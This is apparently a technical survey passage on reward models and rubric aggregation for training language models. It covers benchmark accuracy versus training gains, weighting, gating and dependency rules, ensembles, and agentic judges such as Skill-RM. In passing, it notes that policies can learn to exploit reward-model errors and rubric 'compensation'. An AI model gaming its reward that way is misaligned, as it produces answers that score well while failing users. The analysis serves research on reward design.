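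To test the measure, they trained four small policies with 13 reward models each, using ArmoRM as the gold model and repeating every run three times. They put rewards on a common scale within each batch. From their published results, one can calculate the Spearman correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain in true reward. The last column uses prompts and answers from RewardBench 2, with ArmoRM's preferences as labels.

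| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Shang and colleagues say harm-aware accuracy usually predicts better, but acknowledge that its correlations stay below 0.4 and are sometimes negative. The improvement comes entirely from the two Llama policies. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures rank the reward models identically, probably because this untuned policy writes such poor answers that the average $\bar V$ excuses almost no errors. With 13 reward models, a correlation must be about 0.56 to be significant by the usual test, and neither measure reaches that on the training prompts. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely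 to write didn't consistently help.

The only large figure in the table, −0.9 for OLMo, is negative, meaning that the reward models that agreed best with ArmoRM on RewardBench 2's items produced some of the smallest gains for that policy. ArmoRM supplied both the labels and the measure of success, so disagreement about what counts as a good answer can't explain this. Shang and colleagues attribute RewardBench 2's weak predictions to its prompts, which differ from the ones used in training.

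The result of training with a reward model can depend heavily on the policy being trained. InternLM2-1.8B came last on Personalized RewardBench but did well in both of that paper's experiments. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain for OLMo and the worst result for each of the other three policies. After Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained with it, a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained version's answers to the untrained version's in less than 1% of comparisons. The reward model's accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, slightly above the median.

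### Whether accuracy is at least necessary

RewardBench 2 accepts that accuracy isn't sufficient for successful training but maintains that a good benchmark score is a prerequisite. The paper's own training runs support this only at the very bottom of the scale. The reward model that scored 6.1 made the policy much worse, and one that scored 22.1 left its performance unchanged. But the one that scored 41.4 improved the policy by 2.3 points, as much as the best of the three Llama-based reward models that scored around 70.

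Shang and colleagues' results include a harder test of whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result of training. RM-Gemma-2B scores 30.6 on RewardBench 2, barely better than guessing, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1, the highest score that Malik and colleagues list. For the win rates below, GPT models compared each trained policy with its untrained version.

| Policy | Gain in true reward, RM-Gemma-2B | Gain in true reward, Skywork | Win rate, RM-Gemma-2B | Win rate, Skywork |
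|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.329 | 0.238 | 76.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.403 | 0.362 | 73.3% | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.275 | 0.213 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.011 | 2.179 | 91.9% | 95.7% |

Training with the low-scoring reward model produced better results for three of the four policies, by both measures. This contradicts the claim that good training results require a good benchmark score, at least for small policies and short training. Each run made only two passes over about 10,000 prompts, and a less accurate reward model is more likely to do damage later, once the policy has trained long enough to exploit its errors. The prompts were also mostly ordinary requests, whereas RewardBench 2 concentrates on hard ones. A policy that must get facts or mathematics right might well need the higher-scoring reward model.

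The builders' claim may still hold in a weaker form, that a reward model needs to be accurate on the prompts and answers it will score in training. On the training prompts, RM-Gemma-2B agreed with ArmoRM on 77.8% of pairs and the Skywork model agreed with it on 79.6%, a gap of less than two points, compared with more than 50 on the benchmark. A general benchmark can't measure this accuracy for every developer, but developers can measure it themselves by labelling a few hundred pairs of their own policy's answers and checking how often the reward model ranks them correctly and how far apart it scores them. A short trial run afterwards may also be worthwhile, since InternLM2-1.8B's accuracy on the training prompts didn't indicate which policy it would improve and which it would ruin.

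## How several criteria are combined into one score

In Shang and colleagues' experiment with two constraints per prompt, the policy learned different behavior depending on how the researchers combined the same two checks into one reward. Anyone who judges answers by several criteria needs such an aggregation rule, because best-of-N selection must pick one answer and reinforcement learning must make each answer more or less probable. Researchers disagree about how much is lost when criteria as different as a correct dose, three bullet points and a calm tone are put on one scale.

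### Four rules and one example

Let $s_k$ be an answer's score on criterion $k$, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ the weight of that criterion. Developers most often use a weighted average:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with few criteria and prompts with many. The ratio of two weights determines how much gain on one criterion offsets a loss on the other. If correctness has weight 5 and format has weight 3, losing 0.3 on correctness lowers the reward as much as losing 0.5 on format, however good or bad the answer is otherwise.

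The minimum allows no exchange at all, since an answer is only as good as its worst criterion:

$$R_{\text{min}} = \min_k s_k$$

Taking the minimum score across criteria is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose an answer meets all eight criteria in a rubric, but the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each one. If the errors are independent, the minimum is 0 for 34% of such answers, while an equally weighted average falls only from 1 to 0.95 in expectation.

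A gate, or veto, applies this strictness to a few essential criteria and averages the rest:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = g \cdot R_{\text{avg}}, \qquad g \in \{0,1\}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies two gates. The first is 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or gets only partial marks on two or more of them. The second is 0 if the answer breaks a basic rule of form, such as by repeating itself endlessly or mixing languages. Less important criteria affect the score only if the answer passes both gates.

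Finally, a developer can give a language model the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, and ask for a single rating. This holistic score has no formula to inspect, because the model determines how much each criterion counts each time it rates an answer.

Suppose correctness has weight 5, format 3 and tone 2. Answer P is correct but has the wrong format and a poor tone. Answer Q has the right format and a good tone but is wrong.

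| Rule | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Average with equal weights | 0.33 | 0.67 | Q |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Correctness gate, then weighted average | 0.50 | 0 | P |
| Holistic score | – | – | Up to the judge |

(True-or-false verdicts make ties common, so Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, replace them with the judge's probabilities.)

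All the formulas use the same six judgments, and none relies on a factual mistake about the answers. They differ in whether they let good format and tone make up for an error. Whether they should depends on what the answer is for. Almost nobody would accept a wrong paracetamol dose because the bullet points were tidy, but many people would forgive a wrong date in an otherwise charming wedding toast. Choosing a formula is therefore a value judgment, even when the developer weights all the criteria equally.

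If correctness has more than half the total weight, a weighted average always scores a right answer above a wrong one, as a gate does. The two rules still differ when every answer in a group is wrong, which often happens on hard prompts. The weighted average gives a wrong answer with good format and tone a higher score than one without them, so GRPO trains the policy to present its wrong answers well. The gate gives them all 0, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

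### How much failure an average forgives

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls what happened to Q "compensation", meaning that an answer misses a critical criterion but regains the reward by meeting easier ones. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends a simple check for this, which is to calculate how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails one requirement essential to the task and meets all the others.

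A weighted average can give a high score to an answer that fails an essential criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. It has two essential criteria (the right formula and a safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one "pitfall" to avoid. Each essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, each important one 0.7, the optional one 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but does everything else right loses 1.0 and keeps 81% of the score, whereas the gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* would give it 0.

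A milder remedy is to group criteria that only make sense together, and give credit for the group only if the answer meets all of them. The rest of the rubric still counts if the answer misses that credit.

Even well-chosen weights may not have the intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can score good answers above bad ones on every criterion, but by wider margins on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 for a right dose and 0.6 for a wrong one, but 0.9 for a calm tone and 0.1 for a harsh one. With weights of 5 for dose and 2 for tone, the right dose adds $5 \times 0.2 = 1.0$ to the weighted sum and the calm tone adds $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, so tone affects the ranking more than dose does. To correct this, the paper rescales each score with a nonlinear function before adding them.

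GRPO further changes how much each criterion counts. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so a criterion that every answer in the group meets has no effect, whatever its weight. As the policy learns to meet the easy criteria, the harder ones account for more of the difference in reward between answers, even if the weights stay the same.

### Learning the weights from preferences

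In 2024, two teams built reward models that score several attributes and then combine them. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 models, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, predict five ratings from 0 to 4: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Since the ratings are absolute, a 4 on one prompt is meant to be better than a 2 on another, which is not true of Bradley–Terry scores. For training policies, the team combined three of the ratings into a "goodness" score with the same weights for every prompt:

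$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

The 70-billion-parameter model's combined score on RewardBench also included 0.55 times complexity minus 0.4 times verbosity, so wordy answers lost points.

The weights came from a search for the values that best separated chosen from rejected answers on RewardBench's prompts. Five weights can't overfit almost 3,000 pairs by much. But the benchmark's labels determined how the team traded the criteria off against each other in training, and nobody had to decide whether those trade-offs were right for users.

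Correctness also dominates the combined score more than the weights alone would indicate. In the human ratings, correctness varies about twice as much as coherence, because nearly all the answers were coherent. If the model's scores vary in the same proportion, correctness has about 3.5 times the influence of coherence, although its weight is only 1.8 times as large. Helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, so including it counts much the same quality a second time.

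Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, considered fixed weights too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a student asks for help with algebra. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 attributes and has a small additional network, which they call a gating layer, that reads the prompt and sets the weights:

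$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} g_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

Here $r_k$ is the score on attribute $k$, and the weights $g_k(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1. The gating layer sets these weights and does not veto answers. The subtraction corrects for length, since most of the attributes were strongly correlated with verbosity. The team chose each $\lambda_k$ to bring that correlation to zero on a reference dataset. They trained the attribute scores on ratings, which, unlike preference labels, distinguish a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 from a pair rated 2 and 3. They then trained the gating layer on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

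ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built from, and nearly matched an Nvidia model with more than forty times as many parameters. The gains were largest on trick questions (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3). But the published comparison doesn't include a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so the improvement could come from the extra rating data as much as from the gating layer. The gating layer was also trained on preference labels, so its weights reflect the average trade-off of whoever supplied the labels.

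### Asking which criterion matters more

When a rubric is new for every prompt, there are no past choices to learn its weights from. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how equal weights go wrong in that case. In the first, an answer that names the wrong city as the capital of France beats one that correctly names Paris, because it has a heading and a friendly closing line, and these two minor criteria together outweigh the essential one. In the second, three criteria describe the same recommendation in different words, so an answer gets credit for it three times.

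The obvious fix is to ask a language model for a number for each criterion, but models do this poorly. Yang and colleagues ask a simpler question: which of these two criteria matters more for this prompt? They ask it about every pair, in both orders, and record the replies in a matrix. The entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed ratio $\alpha$ if criterion $i$ wins both times, $1/\alpha$ if it loses both times, and 1 otherwise. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, a method that Thomas Saaty published in 1977:

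$$A\,w = \lambda_{\max}\, w, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

If the replies are perfectly consistent, the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of criteria. A larger value means the replies conflict more, as when the model ranks format above tone, tone above length, and length above format. If they conflict too much, the model compares all the pairs again while referring to its earlier reasons.

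Suppose the model ranks correctness above format and format above tone when comparing P and Q. With $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and Q wins by 0.51 to 0.49. With $\alpha = 3$, the weights are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and P wins by 0.58 to 0.42. Agreeing on the order of importance is therefore not enough to decide between P and Q, because someone still has to choose how much more the higher-ranked criteria count.

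Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of answer pairs, keeping the criteria and judgments fixed and changing only the weights. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly. The fourth column uses the importance categories from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

| Test | Equal weights | Model assigns numbers | Model assigns categories | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
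| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% |

On average, pairwise comparison gains 2.6 points over equal weights, while the much simpler categories gain 1.5. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each test, which probably inflates their method's results a little. However, accuracy was nearly the same for every $\alpha$ of 2 or more.

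The differences were larger after training. Yang and colleagues trained three small policies with GRPO and measured how often a judge preferred their answers on AlpacaEval, correcting for length. The win rates were 19.1%, 33.8% and 43.7% with equal weights, and 23.5%, 37.7% and 46.4% with the new weights. The method takes 56 comparisons for a rubric with eight criteria, but a developer only has to run them once per prompt. Yang and colleagues warn that a general model may not know which criteria matter most in a field such as medicine.

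Other experiments found that weights hardly matter. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) also held criteria and judgments fixed, and found that neither a hierarchy of criteria nor an alternative weighting scheme consistently improved accuracy. But its baseline already weighted each criterion by importance from 1 to 5, so the result shows only that refining reasonable weights adds little. Gunjal and colleagues' result is stronger evidence. When they removed the importance labels from their medical rubrics, the trained policy's score on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, rose slightly from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

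These findings are easier to reconcile given that weights can change the winner only when each answer is better than the other on some criterion. In about half of IF-RewardBench's possible pairs, one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so it wins under any positive weights. Even in the remaining pairs, changing the weights often doesn't change the winner, since most of the criteria may still favor the same answer. A test with few conflicts between criteria will therefore show little benefit from better weights. Bad weights can matter more in training, because the policy can learn to produce exactly the answers that those weights score too highly.

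### When one criterion depends on another

A weighted sum also scores each criterion separately, even when one matters only if another is met, and no choice of weights can fix this. Suppose a rubric for the paracetamol question gives 5 points for the right limit and 3 for supporting the limit with the official leaflet. An answer that states the wrong limit and cites the leaflet for it still earns the 3 points, although a citation for a false statement has no value and may make the error more convincing.

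Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this false credit in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. The judge may have scored both criteria correctly, since the answer does cite the leaflet. The error comes from adding the scores as if the criteria were independent. Penalties can go wrong in the same way. A rubric might deduct points for omitting a medical caveat, but that deduction makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

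Their remedy, GEAR, begins with a language model that draws a graph of such dependencies for each rubric. A link runs from a "parent" criterion to a "child" that relies on it. If $p_i$ is the judge's score on criterion $i$, GEAR replaces it with

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

and then takes the usual weighted sum of the $q_i$. The constant $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the child's credit that survives if the parent fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the child applies only if the parent holds, as with the caveat. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 gives back the ordinary sum.

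Suppose the judge gives the paracetamol answer 0.1 for the limit and 0.9 for the citation. The ordinary sum, divided by the total weight of 8, is 0.40. If the limit is a strong prerequisite for the citation, the citation's score falls to $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.25$, and the total falls to 0.16. If the limit had scored 0.9, the citation's score would have fallen only to 0.83, and the total would have been 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary sum.

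Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on rubrics for medicine, writing and law, changing only the aggregation rule. Hard gating uses the same graph but gives a child criterion no credit when its parent fails. The scores are averages over three benchmarks and three runs.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
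| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards credit whenever the judge wrongly fails a parent criterion, a weakness it shares with taking the minimum score. Strict rules need a reliable judge, so a developer with a noisy one may do better to reduce the credit for dependent criteria when a parent fails than to remove it entirely.

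The structure of the graph matters too. On the medical benchmark, the real graph scored 62.9, while a graph with randomly rewired links scored 55.8, slightly below the ordinary sum's 56.7. Two annotators checked 180 of the links and accepted 91.7%, but nobody measured how many links were missing. The gains also persisted with other judges, and in a blind comparison people preferred answers from policies trained with GEAR 73% of the time, excluding ties.

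Rewording the criteria achieves a good part of this gain without a graph. When the team wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it (for example, "cites the leaflet in support of the correct limit") and used an ordinary sum, the average over both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

GEAR also suppresses some credit that answers deserve. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 65% of the child criterion's credit when the dependency was satisfied, compared with 23% for hard gating. It handles only dependencies in which failing one criterion undermines another, so it can't represent cases where meeting either of two criteria is enough, such as when an answer may cite the leaflet or a pharmacist.

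### Leaving the combination to the judge

A holistic judge could in principle handle all of this, because it can detect that a citation supports a false claim or that three criteria describe the same thing. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a holistic judge works better than a formula. Language models used reference answers to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers of a 7-billion-parameter policy during GRPO training. In the "explicit" version, it judged each criterion separately and a formula took the weighted average. In the "implicit" version, it was given the whole rubric with the importance labels and produced one rating from 1 to 10.

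The implicit version had the best results overall. In relative terms, it improved on a judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It had a smaller but consistent lead over a judge that saw the reference answer instead of a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weighted sums "offer more control but can be brittle", and leave the choice to the developer.

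The comparison is limited because the explicit version used only one hand-picked set of four weights, with no gate and no allowance for dependencies. It shows that a judge can beat a simple formula, but better formulas might close the gap. Lv and colleagues later added GEAR to the explicit version and raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average from 59.6 to 65.1, but they did not run the implicit version.

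A holistic rating also needs only one judgment per answer instead of seven or eight, but the developer can't check it. If the judge rates the bicarbonate answer 8 out of 10, nobody can tell whether it missed the wrong dose or counted it as a minor error. The developer also can't change the weights afterwards, or be sure that the judge uses the same weights for two answers to the same prompt.

### Combining whole reward models

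Some developers combine several existing reward models into an ensemble, in the hope that each measures something the others don't. The simplest method rescales each model's scores to a common range and averages them. A variant adds up $\log \sigma(\tilde{s}_k - m_k)$, where $\tilde{s}_k$ is the rescaled score from model $k$ and $m_k$ is that model's median. This function flattens out for high scores and drops steeply for low ones, so the sum behaves like something between an average and a minimum. An answer two points above the median on one model and two below on another gets −2.25, while an answer at the median on both gets −1.39, although their averages are equal.

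Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSPF*, argue that both methods combine the models too late, after each has already squeezed its evidence into one number. CSPF takes the internal representations of three reward models instead. It separates each into a part that the models have in common and a part specific to that model, and trains a new network on Arena votes to turn these parts into a score. The three original models stay unchanged. The table shows accuracy on other Arena votes and on the human votes in PPE, which played no part in the training. (Zhang and colleagues average over six parts of PPE, so their figures differ from PPE scores reported elsewhere.)

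| Method | Arena votes | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| OffsetBias alone | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, alone | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Average of the three scores | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| Log-sigmoid sum of the three scores | 56.6% | 59.5% |
| Skywork's representation, with a trained network | 66.8% | 61.2% |
| CSPF, all three representations | 68.0% | 61.7% |

Averaging the three models did worse than using the best one alone, because the two weak models outweighed the strong one. CSPF did best, but most of its lead comes from training on Arena votes. A similar network that uses only Skywork's representation scores within 1.2 points of CSPF on Arena and 0.5 on PPE, so the other two models add roughly that much. Adding four more models, including specialists in mathematics and code, made the results worse.

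Zhang and colleagues did not use CSPF to select answers or train a policy, so whether the extra accuracy would help with either is unknown. CSPF also doesn't show developers the trade-offs between criteria. Its output is still a single number, and Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't recover explicit human criteria.

### Whether one number undoes the work

Critics of rubric rewards can object that every rule described here produces a number with no reasons attached, much like a preference label. If a developer collects eight judgments and adds them up, P and Q both score 0.5, and the policy learns from a number that doesn't show how either answer did on each criterion. The average can also improve while answers get worse on one criterion.

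Training a policy on several criteria requires deciding how much each one counts. The policy may receive a separate reward for each criterion, but each training step makes a single update to its parameters, so even methods that keep the rewards separate for longer must eventually weight them against each other. If the developer doesn't choose the weights, the scales of the scores determine them. The developer can choose them openly and compare the policy's scores on each criterion before and after training to see which ones fell.

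Evaluation has no such constraint. Xie and colleagues point out that judgments on single criteria determine the overall preference, but they cannot be recovered from it. A benchmark can therefore publish the whole table and let readers apply their own rule. It can also report how far each result depends on the rule. If one answer is at least as good on every criterion, its win needs no further explanation. For P and Q, the benchmark would report that P wins if correctness has more than half of the weight and Q wins if it has less. A reward model that disagrees with the label on such a pair may have misjudged a criterion or may have weighted the criteria differently, and the table makes it possible to distinguish the two.

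## Systems that combine verifiers, references, checklists and rubrics

Since 2025, several teams have built systems that choose checks for each prompt, run them and combine the results into one reward. The systems differ most in how they weigh the results against each other.

For example, a shop takes 15% off a £240 coat and then 10% off the reduced price. The user asks for the final price on a last line that begins with "Answer:". Answer A correctly works out £183.60 but leaves out the last line. Answer B takes 25% off the original price and ends with "Answer: £180".

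### Adding checks to a preference score

RewardAgent, one of the earliest of these systems, adds the results of checks to an ordinary reward score. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, write the sum as

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i\in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model. $A_x$ is the set of checkers that suit prompt $x$, $a_i$ is the result of checker $i$, and $\lambda$ and $w_i$ are weights. A language model, the router, reads the prompt and picks from two checkers. The factuality checker lists the claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence on those claims only, and scores each answer 0 or 1. The constraint checker extracts requirements such as a word limit, writes a Python test for each, repairs any test that crashes, and averages the results.

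Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1. If the router calls both checkers for the coat problem, A gets a point for the price and B gets a point for the last line. These points cancel out, so the answer with the higher general preference score from ArmoRM wins.

With GPT-4o mini running the router and checkers, RewardAgent averaged 72.5% on pairs that turn on facts or constraints. ArmoRM alone scored 56.5% and GPT-4o mini alone 45.9%. Removing the checkers shows what each one contributed (the last column uses 444 pairs that the team built itself):

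| Version | RM-Bench, chat | JudgeBench, knowledge | Constraint pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Without the factuality checker | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Without the constraint checker | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Without either | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |

Each checker mainly helps on the pairs it was meant for, which is good evidence that the checks work as intended. But the average fell to 70.3% when the factuality checker used a search engine instead of the model's own knowledge, possibly because the search returned irrelevant text. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that 72.5% leaves much room for improvement and that they built only two checkers.

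Fixed weights can also become outdated. Skill-RM (Chen et al.) re-ran RewardAgent with Qwen3.5-27B, a much stronger open model. RewardAgent averaged 76.3 on RewardBench 2 (without the Ties items), RM-Bench and JudgeBench, while Qwen3.5-27B judging on its own averaged 83.9. This is probably because ArmoRM's score still has the same weight, although the new model is a better judge than ArmoRM.

### How Skill-RM works

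Skill-RM, released in June 2026, gives the judge written instructions instead of a formula. It borrows the format of agent skills, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference files that a language model opens only when it needs them. Skill-RM's skill consists of a procedure $\mathcal{M}$ and a bank of resources $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathcal{S} = (\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{U}), \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{u_1, \dots, u_K\}$$

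The procedure sets out the criteria, when to open a resource, what evidence to record and what form the judgment should take. Each resource has an entry that gives its type, its content, the cases it suits and how to use it. There are five types:

| Type | What it provides | Example for the coat problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Criteria and their priorities | Correctness, following instructions |
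| Reference | Material to check an answer against | A worked solution, if the developer has one |
| Checklist | Separate requirements to tick off | "The last line begins with 'Answer:'" |
| Verifier | A program that tests the answer | Python to calculate the price |
| Calibration or aggregation rule | Guards against bias, and advice on conflicting evidence | "Don't prefer an answer for its length" |

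Chen and colleagues drafted the entries with an AI coding assistant, using research papers, existing judge prompts and benchmark documentation. They then edited and merged the entries, removed anything that could reveal the test labels, and froze the bank before testing.

A judgment is a sequence of actions and results:

$$\tau = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T, z)$$

Here $a_t$ is the judge's action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the action returns, and $z$ is the final judgment. At first, the judge can only load the skill or answer directly. Its prompt recommends loading the skill when an exact constraint, a calculation, a doubtful fact, a safety question or a close call could change the verdict. For the coat problem, the sequence might be:

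1. The judge loads the skill, because Python can check both the price and the last line.
2. It reads the procedure and identifies two requirements, the correct price and the last line.
3. It opens the rubric and the aggregation rule, and leaves the other documents closed.
4. It runs Python to calculate $240 \times 0.85 \times 0.90 = 183.60$ and to extract the last line of each answer.
5. It records the evidence and names a winner.

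Formally, each evidence record $e_m = (c_m, q_m, s_m)$ contains a criterion $c_m$, an observation $q_m$ and a verdict $s_m$ on that criterion. Answer A would have two records. In the first, the price matches Python's result, so A meets the criterion. In the second, no line begins with "Answer:", so A fails the criterion. The final judgment $z = (\mathcal{E}, d)$ combines the set of records $\mathcal{E}$ with a decision $d$. A fixed readout then converts $d$ into a number for a single answer or the winner's label for a comparison.

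The judge has already made the decision, so the readout does no weighing. The procedure has the judge prioritize "hard correctness, instruction following, safety, factuality, and required output format", but doesn't specify weights or whether the order matters. A would probably win because correctness is listed first. Skill-RM is therefore closer to a holistic score based on better evidence than to a weighted average or a gate.

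The records are also less detailed in practice than in the design. The skill file for the main benchmark runs requires only a verdict, a confidence level, a list of the resources used and a short reason. A developer can read the log of actions, but the judge doesn't have to give a verdict on each criterion.

For training, Chen and colleagues wrote a separate skill that returns the number of requirements met, the total number of requirements and a score, which is normally the fraction met. If a checklist contains the two requirements of the coat problem, A and B both score 0.5. Skill-RM could therefore rank A above B when it compares the answers but give both the same reward in training.

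### Skill-RM on the benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of giving Qwen3.5-27B the same item-specific material, which is extra information about individual test items, such as evidence about the answer or a list of the constraints.

| Set-up | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| Resources pasted into the prompt | 77.7 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 81.0 |
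| Resources and item-specific material pasted in | 84.6 | 74.9 | 86.6 | 82.0 |
| Python tool only | 82.7 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| Skill-RM | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Skill-RM with item-specific material | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 89.1 |

They conclude that the gains come from how the skill organizes the resources, since neither the pasted text nor the Python tool helped on average. The figures only partly support this, because pasting in the item-specific material raised two of the three scores, one by almost six points. The average fell only because the RM-Bench score dropped by 15 points.

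The comparison also needs a judge with the documents in its prompt and a Python tool. Skill-RM had both the documents and Python, but one alternative had only the documents and the other had only Python. A judge with both might have done as well as Skill-RM, and testing one would show whether opening documents on demand matters.

Skill-RM's judge can also take several steps, while the plain judge gives a short explanation and a verdict. Chen and colleagues turned off the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, for every set-up. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that turning this mode on raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 from 57.0 to 67.6, with no skill or rubric. Some of Skill-RM's gain may therefore come from its judge doing more work on each item.

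Skill-RM raised the average for all four Qwen3.5 judges tested, from 60.8 to 66.2 for the smallest and from 76.1 to 84.1 for the largest. Adding item-specific material then helped the three larger models but lowered the smallest model's average to 65.7. Chen and colleagues suggest that small models are less reliable at selecting and applying resources.

### Selecting answers and training policies

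For best-of-10 selection, Chen and colleagues used ready-made sets of ten answers from JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges on such tasks. The judge compared the answers in pairs, keeping the winner each time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, there was almost no room for improvement, as the plain judge reached 97.7%, Skill-RM 97.8% and a perfect selector 97.9%. Skill-RM had clearer gains on tasks with precise instructions and on one of two programming tests. On the other, BigCodeBench, it did only slightly better than the plain judge and remained far below a perfect selector.

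The training experiment used GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy that had not yet had preference training. Training with Skill-RM's rewards raised its average on three instruction-following tests from 37.0 to 45.9. The finished version of Tulu 3 scored 45.1, and a policy trained with VerIF, an earlier system by members of the RewardAgent team, scored 44.7. Skill-RM and VerIF tied on IFBench. Skill-RM led by 1.1 points on IFEval, a difference of six prompts out of 541 that could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues describe the margins as modest.

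A supplementary experiment is more informative because every run used the same judge model. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from the untrained policy and scored a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

| Reward | Average on the three tests |
|---|---|
| Plain judge | 40.7 |
| Plain judge with Python | 43.1 |
| Skill-RM with a checklist | 44.8 |
| The same, with each prompt's checking code in the judge's prompt | 45.6 |
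| The same, with the checking code as a skill resource | 44.4 |

Skill-RM improved on the plain judge by about four points, but Python alone accounted for more than half of that gain. In the last two rows, the checking code helped more in the prompt than as a resource the judge had to open, which contradicts the benchmark results. Results for other variants varied between tests, so the best place for such information seems to depend on the task.

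When the judge's output was invalid, Chen and colleagues gave the answer a reward of 0.5, which they say kept such failures from counting for or against it. This doesn't work as described, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If three answers score 1 and the fourth gets 0.5 because the judge failed, the fourth answer's advantage is −1.73, so GRPO trains the policy away from an answer that has no valid judgment. Leaving that answer out of the group would avoid the problem.

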